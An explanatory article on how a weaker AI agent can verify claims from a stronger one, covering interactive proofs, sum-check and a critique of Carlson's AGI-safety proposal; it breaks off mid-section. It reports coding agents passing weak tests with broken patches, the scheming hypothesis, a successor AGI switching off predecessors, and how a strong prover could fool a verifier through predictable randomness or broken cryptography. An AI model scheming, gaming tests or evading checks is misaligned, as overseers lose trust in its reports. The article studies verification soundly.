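# Safe interaction between AI agents of unequal ability, and how the weaker can check the stronger

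## Unequal agents and what can be verified about a message

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages with little human direction. When two agents work together and one is far more capable, the weaker one receives messages it could not have worked out itself, such as a program or a plan with a statement that the work is sound. It has to decide whether to act on them without redoing the work. Researchers who study safe interaction between unequal agents try to determine what the weaker agent can establish with less work, and how often it will be wrong. Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem, called interactive proofs, since 1985. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposed applying their methods to "disparately powerful autonomous agents".

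The problem is practical in 2026 because agents now delegate work to other agents. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-writing system in which seven agents share each job, including one that splits it up, one that writes the specifications and one that writes the code. People do not arrange all communication between agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files that nobody had sanctioned, according to the research organisation METR (2026).

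### Agents and capability gaps

Definitions of an agent vary. A typical one, from *ASTELD* (2026), is a language model controlling software that keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps ahead, calls outside tools, and acts without a person's approval at each step. "Autonomous" refers to the last property. It depends on how people configure a system, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out, and not on which tools the system has. A coding agent can carry out many actions from one prompt, whereas a voice assistant such as Siri stops for the user at most steps. Capability, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) equates with benchmark performance, is separate from autonomy, so a weak agent can run for days without supervision and a very strong one may wait for permission before every action.

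A capability gap is the difference between two parties in computing power, knowledge or skill at the task in hand.

Computing power can matter even to a player that knows everything about its situation. *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes a game in which one player has perfect information but can only follow strategies too simple to use everything it observes. Whenever that player guesses wrong, its opponent takes the full prize.

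A gap in knowledge arises when one party has seen something that the other has not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, created such a gap by giving an article to the models that argued for an answer and withholding it from the model that judged them. The judge saw only the passages that the others quoted, plus the output of a tool that checked whether each passage appeared in the article. In principle, the better-informed party can close the gap by sharing the document, but it may have an incentive not to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that, as systems become more capable, their incentives to keep information private will restrict exchange more than technical limits on communication do.

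To study a gap in skill, Kenton and colleagues gave both sides the same question, for example in mathematics or logic, and had a small model such as Gemma 7B judge the arguments of the much larger Gemini Pro 1.5. More documents would not have helped the judge much, since it already had all the information the larger model had.

The size of an ability gap depends on the task and on who the weaker party is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had one strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue both sides of questions about recent science and technology, and measured what the judges knew before hearing any argument. Human non-experts picked the correct one of two statements 48.49% of the time, which is about chance. Language-model judges did so 79.58% of the time when the experimenters had not primed them with a belief.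 The same strong model therefore had a much larger knowledge advantage over the human judges than over the model judges.

### Prover and verifier

Suppose a university runs a scheduling agent on a small, cheap model. The agent needs a program that takes the exams, the students enrolled in each and a number of time slots, and returns a timetable in which no student has two exams at once, or reports that no such timetable exists. The program has to handle thousands of exams in a few minutes. The scheduling agent cannot write it, so it passes the specification to a far stronger agent, which sends back a program with a message that the program meets the specification and passed every test in the suite.

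The strong agent is the prover, the more capable and untrusted party that makes a claim and answers questions about it. The scheduling agent is the verifier, the less capable party that questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) starts from a similar case. Under its formal definition, the problem is hard because the verifier aims to reach the true verdict but cannot do so alone, while the prover could reach it but has objectives that do not fully match the verifier's.

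A verifier has reason for caution even with a prover that means well. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend their own code in stages, without telling them how they had done. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. An agent that has missed its own error can sincerely report that its program works.

### Four questions about one message

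The scheduling agent can ask who sent the message, whether the test run took place, whether the program meets the specification, and whether the strong agent will act safely. Each question needs its own evidence, but people easily conflate them because in ordinary life a good answer to one often makes the others look settled.

Authorship is the easiest property of a message to verify. The sender uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it almost instantly, even if the sender is far more capable. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show that any tests ran, because the strong agent can also sign a false statement. To check the test run, the scheduling agent needs a record from the machine that ran the tests, or it can run them itself, which takes far less skill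 than writing the program did.

Even if a test run took place and all tests passed, the program may still be wrong. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test scenario in which a colleague had added code that silently dropped one of 13 tests from the run. The suite correctly reported "12 passed". GPT-6 Astra caught the omission because it opened every file before it replied. A receiver with only the result line would have had no sign that a test was missing.

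The tests can also run in full and still check too little. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examined a request to repair the "flush" command of an output component in Django, a web framework. The command should send waiting text immediately. A Qwen coding model left the command ineffective and instead made the component flush after every write. The official test wrote some text, called the command, wrote again, and then checked only that a flush had happened at some point, so the patch passed. The patch also broke output channels that had worked before.

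A pass can mislead even when the agent has tested the relevant part of the code. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) classified 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B by what the agent had tested when it first got a pass. In 52% of the runs, it had tested the module or file that held the evaluators' hidden tests, but 28% of the patches from those runs still failed those tests. Qwen3.6-27B is a mid-sized model and a stronger prover may well do better, but nothing suggests that the rate would fall to zero.

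So far, "correct" has meant that the program meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what was wanted. In a toy example from Vempaty and colleagues, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the formal specification only requires a result that is not negative. Proof-checking software therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. In their own system, where every program came with an accepted proof tied to a separate specification, 11.48% of the samples on one benchmark and 14.82% on another still failed hidden tests. They do not attribute all of these failures to the specification, so the figures only roughly indicate how often a proved program fails to do what was wanted.

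Even if the scheduling agent knows that the strong agent sent the message, that the tests ran, and that the program produces the timetables the university wants, it still does not know what the strong agent will do next or what else the program does. The specification does not mention privacy, so a program could meet it in full and also copy the enrolment lists to an outside address. A long record of correct programs is good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of intent. Kenton and colleagues mention a hypothesis called scheming, in which a system performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a system would build up the same record as a trustworthy one.

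A message that fails one check may still pass another. If an unsigned, untested timetable arrives from an unknown sender, the scheduling agent can still check whether any student has two exams at once, and the result doesn't depend on who sent the timetable.

### When checking is easier than producing

The timetable is one of many problems where a party can check an answer that it could not have found. Solving a Sudoku may take an evening of false starts, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the printed digits are unchanged. Similarly, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. No publicly known method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on ordinary computers in a practical time, yet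 multiplying the factors still takes a fraction of a second. Carlson uses factoring as an example of how a verifier with an ordinary computer can check a quantum computer's answer. The verifier cannot predict which factors the quantum computer will return, but it can multiply them.

These claims share a form. Write *x* for the problem, *w* for a proposed solution, and *R*(*x*, *w*) for a quick check that gives 1 if *w* solves *x* and 0 otherwise. "Quick" means that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*. The prover's claim is then

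∃*w*: *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1,

or in words, "there is a solution". The prover sends *w*, and the verifier runs *R* once. Complexity theorists call the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates of this kind NP.

The specification also allows the program to report that no timetable exists, and that claim has a different form:

∀*w*: *R*(*x*, *w*) = 0.

When no timetable exists, every candidate fails, so there is no single *w* to send. With only 40 exams and 10 slots, there are already 10⁴⁰ candidates to rule out. Sometimes a short argument is enough. If every two of 11 exams share a student, 10 slots cannot be enough, and the prover only has to name those 11 exams. But many impossible cases contain no such group. Complexity theorists know of no kind of short certificate that works for all of them, and most believe that none exists. The scheduling agent can therefore check any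 timetable the program produces, but it has nothing to check if the program reports only that none exists.

The strong agent's original claim, that the program meets the specification, is also hard to verify because it covers every possible input. One bad output would refute it, but no number of passed tests can confirm it. The scheduling agent can instead check each timetable as it comes, though it then has no way to check a report that no timetable exists. Or it can ask for a formal proof that the program is right on all inputs. Simple software can check such a proof line by line, but the strong agent may not be able to produce one. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that language models produced programs with accepted proofs in 82.2% of cases in Dafny, a language built for verification, but in only 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Newer models have probably raised these rates.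 For the tasks that interest Hammond and Adam-Day, however, it is impractical even to turn the request into a formal specification.

In such cases, the verifier has only an argument in ordinary language to check. It can take the argument one step at a time, which *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as far less demanding than judging the whole. But a language model judging steps near the limit of its competence may reject sound ones and accept flawed ones. It may also fail to notice that it has reached that limit. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which sent email and managed files on their own, could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

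Claims that a plan has no bad effects are even harder to verify. For the impossible timetable, the candidates at least form a finite set and *R* is exact. But suppose the strong agent proposes moving all evening exams to the morning and says no student will be worse off. The scheduling agent can search the enrolment data for clashes, but its records don't mention the student who works nights or the one who takes a parent to hospital before noon, and "worse off" has no agreed test. Naming one such student refutes the claim, but failing to think of one confirms very little. Under what *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls radical asymmetry, the stronger agent may be the only party able to tell whether a measure of success captures the values behind it. If so, the weaker agent depends on the stronger one even to choose what to check.

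## Interactive proofs: how questions and chance let a weak verifier check a strong prover

When the strong agent reports that no timetable exists, it has no short certificate to send. The scheduling agent can still check the report by asking questions, some of them chosen at random. Two versions of this idea appeared independently in 1985. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) contrasts a proof "written down in a book", whose author must answer every possible question in advance, with one "explained in class", where listeners can ask questions at the difficult points. In László Babai's version, King Arthur has to decide whether to believe Merlin, a magician of unlimited intelligence whom he does not trust. Babai and Moran (1988) give a full account of this version.

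Both versions accept a small chance of error. Babai and Moran defend this with the example of testing whether a 300-digit number is prime. If the number is not prime, a standard random test detects this more than half the time. If 1,000 independent tests detect nothing, either the number is prime or an event with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ has occurred, which is far less likely than a cosmic ray having corrupted the computer.

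### Completeness and soundness

Let *L* be the set of true claims of some kind, such as the exam lists for which no timetable exists. The verifier *V* must finish within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The honest prover *P* may compute for as long as it likes. The pair forms an interactive proof for *L* if it meets two conditions for every claim *x*:

- Completeness: if *x* is in *L*, then *V* accepts after talking to *P* with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
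- Soundness: if *x* is not in *L*, then for every prover *P**, *V* accepts after talking to *P** with probability at most ε_s.

Completeness covers only the prover that follows its instructions, while soundness covers every prover, including one that knows the verifier's program and has unlimited computing power. In the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) conclude that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. The scheduling agent therefore doesn't have to estimate how capable the strong agent is, which it would have no good way of doing.

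Under the two conditions, the verifier learns little from a rejection, because the claim may be false, or it may be true and the prover incompetent. To establish that the claim is false, the verifier needs a separate proof of the opposite claim.

A soundness error of 1% means that the verifier has a 1% chance, over its own coin tosses, of accepting a given false claim. The share of accepted claims that are false can be much higher. If a prover submits 1,000 false claims and 10 true ones, the verifier will accept about 10 of the false ones and all 10 true ones, so about half of the claims it accepts will be false. A verifier that faces many attempts needs a soundness error well below one divided by the number of attempts.

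### Repetition and unpredictable questions

The verifier can reduce the chance of error by repeating the protocol. Suppose honest provers always succeed and a cheat survives one run with probability 1/2. If the verifier runs the protocol *k* times with new coin flips and accepts only when every run succeeds, a cheat survives with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for *k* = 20. If honest provers sometimes fail as well, the verifier can go by the majority of the runs. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that allows honest provers to fail, and cheats to succeed, with probability up to 1/3. Even then, 101 runs bring the chance of a wrong majority below 0.3%.

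This calculation depends on the runs being independent. Asking a language model 20 times whether an argument is sound does not reduce the chance of error if the model makes the same mistake each time.

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) notes that without coin tosses, interactive proofs cover only NP, the claims that already have short certificates. A prover could predict every question from a verifier that tosses no coins, so it could write out the whole conversation beforehand and send that as a certificate. The same limit applies to a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Checking more than NP therefore means tolerating some soundness error, although protocol designers can always remove the error on true claims.

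As Babai and Moran stress, the verifier also has to toss the coins itself. This makes the result hard to pass on, because a third party who reads the transcript cannot tell whether the questions were random or agreed in advance. The scheduling agent may therefore be entirely convinced and still have nothing that would convince another agent. Babai and Moran suggest that, for some protocols, people could agree on a certified random source, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and record the prover's reply to it.

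### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. To show that they are not, it would have to rule out every relabelling, and 30 points can be relabelled in about 2.7 × 10³² ways. According to Shu and colleagues, nobody knows whether a short certificate always exists for the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic.

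Goldreich and colleagues found a simple interactive proof. Call the graphs *G*₀ and *G*₁. In each round:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose *G*₀ or *G*₁.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result, *H*, to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs *H* came from.
4. The verifier rejects if the answer is wrong.

Suppose *G*₀ is a hexagon and *G*₁ consists of two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point lies on two lines. A shuffled hexagon is still one connected ring, so a prover can always tell it from two triangles. The verifier could do the same with graphs this small, but it may have no workable method for large ones. A prover with unlimited computing power can try every relabelling, so if the graphs differ by more than their labels, an honest prover always answers correctly.

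Now suppose the claim is false and both graphs are hexagons with different labels. Every shuffled hexagon *H* is equally likely to have come from either graph, so it contains no information about the coin, however much computing power the prover has. The prover guesses right with probability 1/2 in each round and passes all *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The verifier can check the answers, even though it could not have worked them out, because it knows which graph it started from.

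The coin must stay secret here, since a prover that saw it could answer correctly whether or not the graphs differed. A weak agent that takes its "random" numbers from a predictable generator loses the guarantee for the same reason. In 1986, Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that every claim with a secret-coin proof also has one in which the prover sees all the coins. Goldwasser and colleagues had believed a year earlier that secret coins let a verifier check more kinds of claim than public ones. In a public-coin proof, the verifier reveals each random choice only after the prover has sent the answer that the choice will test.

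### The sum-check protocol

The most widely used public-coin proof is the sum-check protocol, which grew out of *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). It lets a verifier check the sum of an enormous number of terms without adding them up. The terms are the values of a polynomial *g* when each of its variables is 0 or 1, and the verifier only has to evaluate *g* once, at a random point.

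A small case shows how it works. Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* + 3*y* modulo 101, meaning that every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. The four terms are *g*(0,0) = 0, *g*(1,0) = 1, *g*(0,1) = 3 and *g*(1,1) = 6, so the sum is 10. An honest run goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 10. It leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends *g*(*X*,0) + *g*(*X*,1) = 4*X* + 3. The verifier sets *X* to 0 and to 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
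2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, the prover must now show that *g*(5,0) + *g*(5,1) = 23.
3. The prover sends *g*(5,*Y*) = 13*Y* + 5. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a second random number, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 13 × 7 + 5 = 96. The verifier computes *g*(5,7) = 5 + 70 + 21 = 96 for itself and accepts.

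Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. If it sent 4*X* + 3, the first check would fail, because 3 + 7 is not 11. It can instead send 5*X* + 3, which passes because 3 + 8 = 11. But 5*X* + 3 and 4*X* + 3 are equal only at *X* = 0, which is one of 101 points. If the verifier picks 5, the false polynomial gives 28 and the true one gives 23, so the prover must now defend 28. It can try 18*Y* + 5, since 5 + 23 = 28, but this matches the true polynomial 13*Y* + 5 only at *Y* = 0. If the verifier then picks 7, the false polynomial gives 131, which is 30 modulo 101. The verifier computes *g*(5,7), gets 96, and rejects.

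A cheating prover therefore needs luck in one of two rounds. Its chance in each is at most 1/101, whichever false polynomial it sends, so its total chance of fooling the verifier is at most 2/101, or about 2%. The exact maximum is slightly lower, 201/10,201, because the prover needs luck in the second round only if it had none in the first. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) refines the general bound, which also adds up the chances from each round.

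The prover must send its polynomial before it learns which number the verifier has picked. If it knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5, it could send 60*X* + 26. The values at 0 and 1 are 26 and 86, which add up to 112, or 11 modulo 101, so the first check would succeed. At *X* = 5 the polynomial gives 326, or 23 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from there, and the verifier would accept a false sum.

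The verifier must also limit the degree (the highest power of the variable) of the polynomials it accepts. Without a limit, the prover could send a complicated polynomial that equals 4*X* + 3 everywhere except at *X* = 0, where it equals 4. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 11, and the verifier could detect the lie at only one of the 101 points. A limit works because two different polynomials of degree at most *d* can agree at no more than *d* points.

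For *N* variables, degree at most *d* in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime *q*, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most *Nd*/*q*. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) derives this bound by the same reasoning as in the small case. At some point the cheating prover must send a false polynomial, and the next random number exposes it unless that number is one of at most *d* values. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) reports a machine-checked proof of such a bound and also of an honest prover never failing. A flaw in the software that runs the protocol is therefore a more realistic worry than a flaw in the mathematics, which is unlikely.

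### Proving that no timetable exists

Sum-check can settle the claim that no valid timetable exists, which had no certificate. It uses a polynomial that equals 1 for every valid timetable and 0 for every invalid one. The polynomial's sum over all candidates is the number of valid timetables, and the prover has to show that this number is 0.

With 40 exams and 10 slots, four bits can record each exam's slot, for a total of 160 variables. To turn logical conditions into arithmetic, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*. Two bits *a* and *b* are equal exactly when *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) is 1, so multiplying four such expressions, one for each bit position, gives 1 if two exams are in the same slot. Subtracting that product from 1 gives a factor that is 0 when they share a slot. The full polynomial multiplies these factors for every pair of exams that have a student in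 common, along with a factor for each exam that rules out the six unused four-bit codes.

Each variable then has degree at most 40, because an exam can conflict with at most 39 others. If the verifier works modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁶⁰, a positive number of timetables cannot equal 0 modulo that prime, and the probability of error is at most 160 × 40 / 2¹⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The verifier reads 160 polynomials with at most 41 coefficients each and evaluates the full polynomial once. This takes about ten thousand multiplications and doesn't require examining any of the 10⁴⁰ candidate timetables.

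Before 1990, as Lund and colleagues recall, most theorists believed that interactive proofs covered little more than NP and could not handle the hardest claims of the form "no solution exists". Their own protocol checked the value of the permanent, a number computed from a table of zeros and ones. If the table records which of *N* boys and *N* girls are willing to dance together, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off. The permanent is so general that a proof system for it yields one for every claim that no solution exists. The next advances came quickly, in what Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* calls a period of "fierce competition".

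### Shamir's theorem

Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs (the class IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (the class PSPACE). "Modest" means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes.

PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. It includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The answer is yes if the first player has a good move after every possible reply by the opponent, until the game ends. Writing out a winning strategy could take more paper than exists, but a prover can convince a verifier in a manageable number of rounds that there is one. A claim that a plan will succeed whatever an adversary does can take the same form, if someone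 has listed all the adversary's options.

The theorem also means that no protocol with one prover can go beyond PSPACE, and *Lecture Notes 22* explains why. The possible conversations form a tree, and a computer with modest memory can go through it branch by branch to work out how often the best possible prover would succeed. Given enough time, the computer could therefore decide the claim without a prover.

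An interactive proof can check an AI agent's claim only if the claim has an exact mathematical definition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that classical interactive proofs assume a fully specified computation, whereas the correctness of a legal contract, for example, depends on human judgement. Such a judgement acts as an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect, and Shamir's proof does not carry over to computations that consult one. Nobody can write a polynomial for "no student will be worse off" without an agreed test for that phrase.

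The other limit is how much work the theorem may require from an honest prover. In the timetable example, a prover that adds up the terms one at a time must add 2¹⁶⁰ of them, or about 10⁴⁸. Some cases have faster methods, but every known method for problems of this kind takes exponential time in the number of exams in the worst case. The strong agent may have found a clever, correct argument that no timetable exists and still be unable to answer the verifier's questions. The verifier would then reject a true claim, although this would not violate soundness.

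### Doubly efficient proofs

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol in which an ordinary computer can act as the prover. It is a doubly efficient proof, meaning that the honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation and the verifier needs much less. The protocol is still sound against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

The protocol treats a computation as a stack of layers, each made of additions and multiplications whose inputs come from the layer below. The prover begins with a claim about the output at the top. Every value in a layer is a sum over values in the layer below, so the two sides can use sum-check to reduce a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below. They repeat this until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier has and can use to check the claim directly. If the output is false,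 the prover has to defend a false claim about every layer below, except with a small probability at each step.

Suppose a computation has 30 layers with about a million operations in each. Sum-check needs about 40 rounds per layer because it sums over pairs of values in the layer below, and each value can be labeled with 20 bits. The verifier takes part in about 1,200 rounds and reads three numbers in each, plus one short extra message per layer, instead of performing 30 million operations. It must also read the input once.

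The verifier saves the most work when a computation is wide and shallow and its connections follow a regular pattern. If each step depends on the one before, there are as many layers as steps, and the verifier saves little. Researchers have still adapted the protocol to practical tasks. For example, *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) analyses its use for checking updates to a Merkle tree, a data structure that represents a large table by one short fingerprint.

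However, a doubly efficient proof may establish less than the scheduling agent needs to know. The strong agent can run its program on a list of exams and prove that the program's output was "no timetable exists". This rules out a forged output or a hardware error, but not a flaw in the program. If the program gives that output because it gave up too early on a difficult list, the strong agent can still produce a valid proof, even if a timetable exists.

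### Proofs that reveal errors almost everywhere

In the protocols so far, the verifier reads everything the prover sends. A probabilistically checkable proof is a written proof encoded so that the verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen places. The encoding works because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. For example, three numbers from 0 to 100 can be encoded by using them as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 2 and writing down its value at each whole number from 0 to 100. Changing even one of the three numbers changes at least 99 of the 101 values. In the same way, the encoding spreads a single false step in a proof over most of the text. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) showed how to recast computational tasks so that checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's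 length. Theorists then proved that for every claim in NP, a verifier can read a fixed number of bits, however long the proof, and catch a false claim at least half the time. The guarantee holds only if the prover fixes the entire text before learning which places the verifier will read.

### Arguments

One way to stop the prover from changing its text is to have it first send a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole text, then reveal the chosen places in a way the verifier can check against the fingerprint. A prover with enough computing power could find two texts with the same fingerprint and switch between them, so this protocol is an argument, meaning that it is sound only against cheats limited to feasible computation. Goldreich and colleagues describe fooling the verifier of an argument as infeasible but not impossible. Arguments can, however, be extremely short. ZKProof (2020), a standardisation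 initiative, reports strong evidence that interactive proofs for NP claims in general cannot be much shorter than the certificates they replace, whereas arguments that combine sum-check with cryptographic commitments can be. Chen and colleagues note that such systems are already in wide use. Between unequal agents, the weakness is that an argument assumes a limit on the stronger agent's abilities, which the weaker agent is badly placed to judge. A prover that has found a new attack on the cryptography could convince the verifier of any claim, true or false.

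### Zero knowledge

Sometimes the prover wants to convince the verifier without revealing anything else. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, knowing only that the claim is true, could have generated the same conversation without the prover's help, or one that no feasible test can distinguish from it. The graph protocol reveals nothing extra to a verifier that follows the rules, because that verifier already knows which graph it shuffled. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph from elsewhere and learn which of the two it matches. Goldreich and colleagues fixed this flaw and also proved that, if secure encryption exists, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. The strong agent could therefore prove that it has a valid timetable before handing it over, for example while the agents are still negotiating a price.

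## Carlson's proposal to prove each generation of AI safe to the one before

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Kristen Carlson proposes using interactive proofs to establish the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that solves problems at or above the human level in many fields. She expects the first AGI to build a stronger one, which will build a stronger one in turn, perhaps within days or hours. People could not intervene at that speed, so each generation would have to check the next without them. An unsafe successor might switch off its predecessors because it regarded them as a waste of resources.

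### From unequal power to a proof of safety

Carlson's argument runs as follows:

1. Successive generations will differ greatly in power. A later one may, for example, have quantum computers when the earlier one has only ordinary ones.
2. Interactive proofs let a weak verifier check a prover of any power, whatever methods the prover uses.
3. Someone can represent safety, or a related property such as sharing human values, in a form that an interactive proof can handle.
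4. A weaker generation can therefore establish that a stronger one is safe, with a chance of error as small as it likes, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

A scheduling agent that receives a program from a much stronger agent has the same problem, so the argument does not depend on AGIs building each other within hours. Carlson is also right that soundness doesn't depend on what the prover can compute, and she extends this to provers that can solve problems no present method can decide. Such a prover still could not fool the verifier, but its extra power would not let it prove more, because a protocol with one prover cannot go beyond PSPACE.

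Carlson uses interactive proofs to answer Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and the academic editor of her paper. Yampolskiy had argued that people cannot predict the decisions of a more intelligent agent, because anyone who could predict them would be just as intelligent. Carlson replies that a weaker party can still predict classes of behaviour within probabilistic limits. Her reply is reasonable, and her example of checking the factors a quantum computer finds supports it, but the verifier needs a precise claim to check.

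A protocol can easily prove less than the prover claims, as Carlson shows with an example borrowed from a textbook. A prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two wallets have different colours. The verifier holds them behind her back, randomly decides whether to switch them, and then asks the prover which is which. As in the graph protocol, a prover that saw no difference could only guess and would almost certainly fail within 20 rounds. However, passing shows only that the prover can tell the wallets apart. If both were red and one had a scratch, the prover would still pass every round. To conclude that the colours differ, the verifier must already know that the wallets are alike in every other way.

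Carlson lists four necessary conditions for a proof of safety. Someone must:

- identify a property of the AGI to prove, such as value alignment;
- find or invent an interactive proof method for that property;
- develop a representation of the property to which the method applies;
- use a pseudo-random number generator that is compatible with the method.

She adds that the system controlling the AGI's behaviour must belong to a class that people can prove reliable. The hard part is identifying the property to prove and representing it, because computer scientists already have many methods for proving claims once they are in a suitable form.

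The random numbers are easier to obtain, but a pseudo-random generator is a poor choice against a much stronger prover. It expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A prover with enough computing power could try every seed until one reproduced the questions so far, then predict the rest. The guarantee would again depend on the prover's power being limited. Carlson notes that provers might exploit weak generators and points to methods for improving imperfect random sources. A physical source of randomness would avoid the problem.

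### Behaviours as products of primes

Carlson's main example of a representation assigns a different prime number to each axiom and rule in the AGI's control system. An axiom is a basic value or instruction, and a rule combines axioms or earlier results into a new result. A behaviour's number is the product of the primes for the axioms and rules that produced it. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so the product identifies those axioms and rules.

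She illustrates this with a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions that game characters and robots use to choose what to do. In her cartoon robot, a box that tries alternatives in turn has the number 2, a box that runs steps in sequence has 3, and the question "Is task ethical?" has 31. The path to that question passes through one box of the first type and two of the second, so its number is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. This number records only that the robot reached the question, not what the robot counts as ethical or how it answers.

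A smaller system is easier to test. Let the two axioms be 2 and 3, and let the only rule, which combines two axioms, be 5. Applying the rule to both axioms gives the behaviour 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Carlson defines permitted behaviours as those whose numbers share a factor with the axioms and rules, and she treats this as equivalent to being composite, which means being a product of smaller numbers. She defines forbidden behaviours as those that share no factor. Neither test matches what the system can actually derive:

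| Number | Prime factors | Composite? | Shares a factor with 2, 3 or 5? | Derivable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 × 3 × 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 77 | 7 × 11 | Yes | No | No |
| 42 | 2 × 3 × 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | Yes | Yes | No, since it uses no rule |

The number 77 would pass as composite even though it is not a multiple of either axiom. The number 42 is more worrying because it passes both tests. It is a multiple of both axioms, but its third factor, 7, is not the number of any axiom or rule. It could stand for two approved values combined by a rule that nobody approved.

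Carlson's procedure for sampling behaviours includes a partial safeguard. The verifier picks only "well-formed" formulas, which follow the grammar of the system. The prover then tests each formula's number for primality. If the number is composite, the prover supplies a derivation from the axioms and rules, which the verifier can check quickly. If the number shares no factor with those of the axioms and rules, the prover declares the behaviour unsafe.

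How much this helps depends on the grammar. A strict grammar would admit only correct combinations of assigned primes, which excludes 77, 42 and 6. Every formula it admitted would then be derivable, so the primality test could not rule out any more. A looser grammar could admit 42, but the verifier would catch it by requiring a derivation, because none exists. Carlson doesn't say what should happen to a composite number without a derivation, but the verifier could reject it. The primality test adds nothing in either case, because the protection comes from the grammar or the derivation.

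The verifier doesn't need a strong prover for this task either, because it knows the assigned primes and can divide a number by each of them as many times as possible. This reduces 30 to 1 and 42 to 7, and leaves 77 unchanged. A result above 1 means that the number has an unassigned prime factor. The US patent application *System to Prove Safety of Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2023) comes closer to this solution when it tests a behaviour through the factors of its number. Factoring would expose the 7 in 42, but for large numbers it is much harder than dividing by known primes.

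Multiplication also discards the order of the steps. Carlson acknowledges this but considers order irrelevant to whether a number is composite. Order often matters for safety, however. In her robot's tree, "Human approaching?" is 13 and "Seek power station" is 41. These steps contribute 13 × 41 = 533 whether the robot looks for people before it sets off or only afterwards.

Even a perfect test of derivability would not be a test of safety. Carlson notes that a behaviour outside the system may be harmless and simply beyond its scope. A behaviour that the system permits can also be harmful. If the axioms are "answer every request" and "give complete answers", an agent that follows them could give a university's enrolment lists to a stranger, and this would be permitted under the encoding. The translation into primes does not remove the specification gap, which is the difference between a stated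 property and what people meant by it.

### Detecting a forged control system

If the encoding permits whatever follows from the axioms, a single bad axiom can ruin the system. Carlson gives the example of someone adding "terminate all humans". She therefore wants the verifier to check the control system an AGI presents against a trusted reference copy. For this she adapts an existing test for read-once branching programs.

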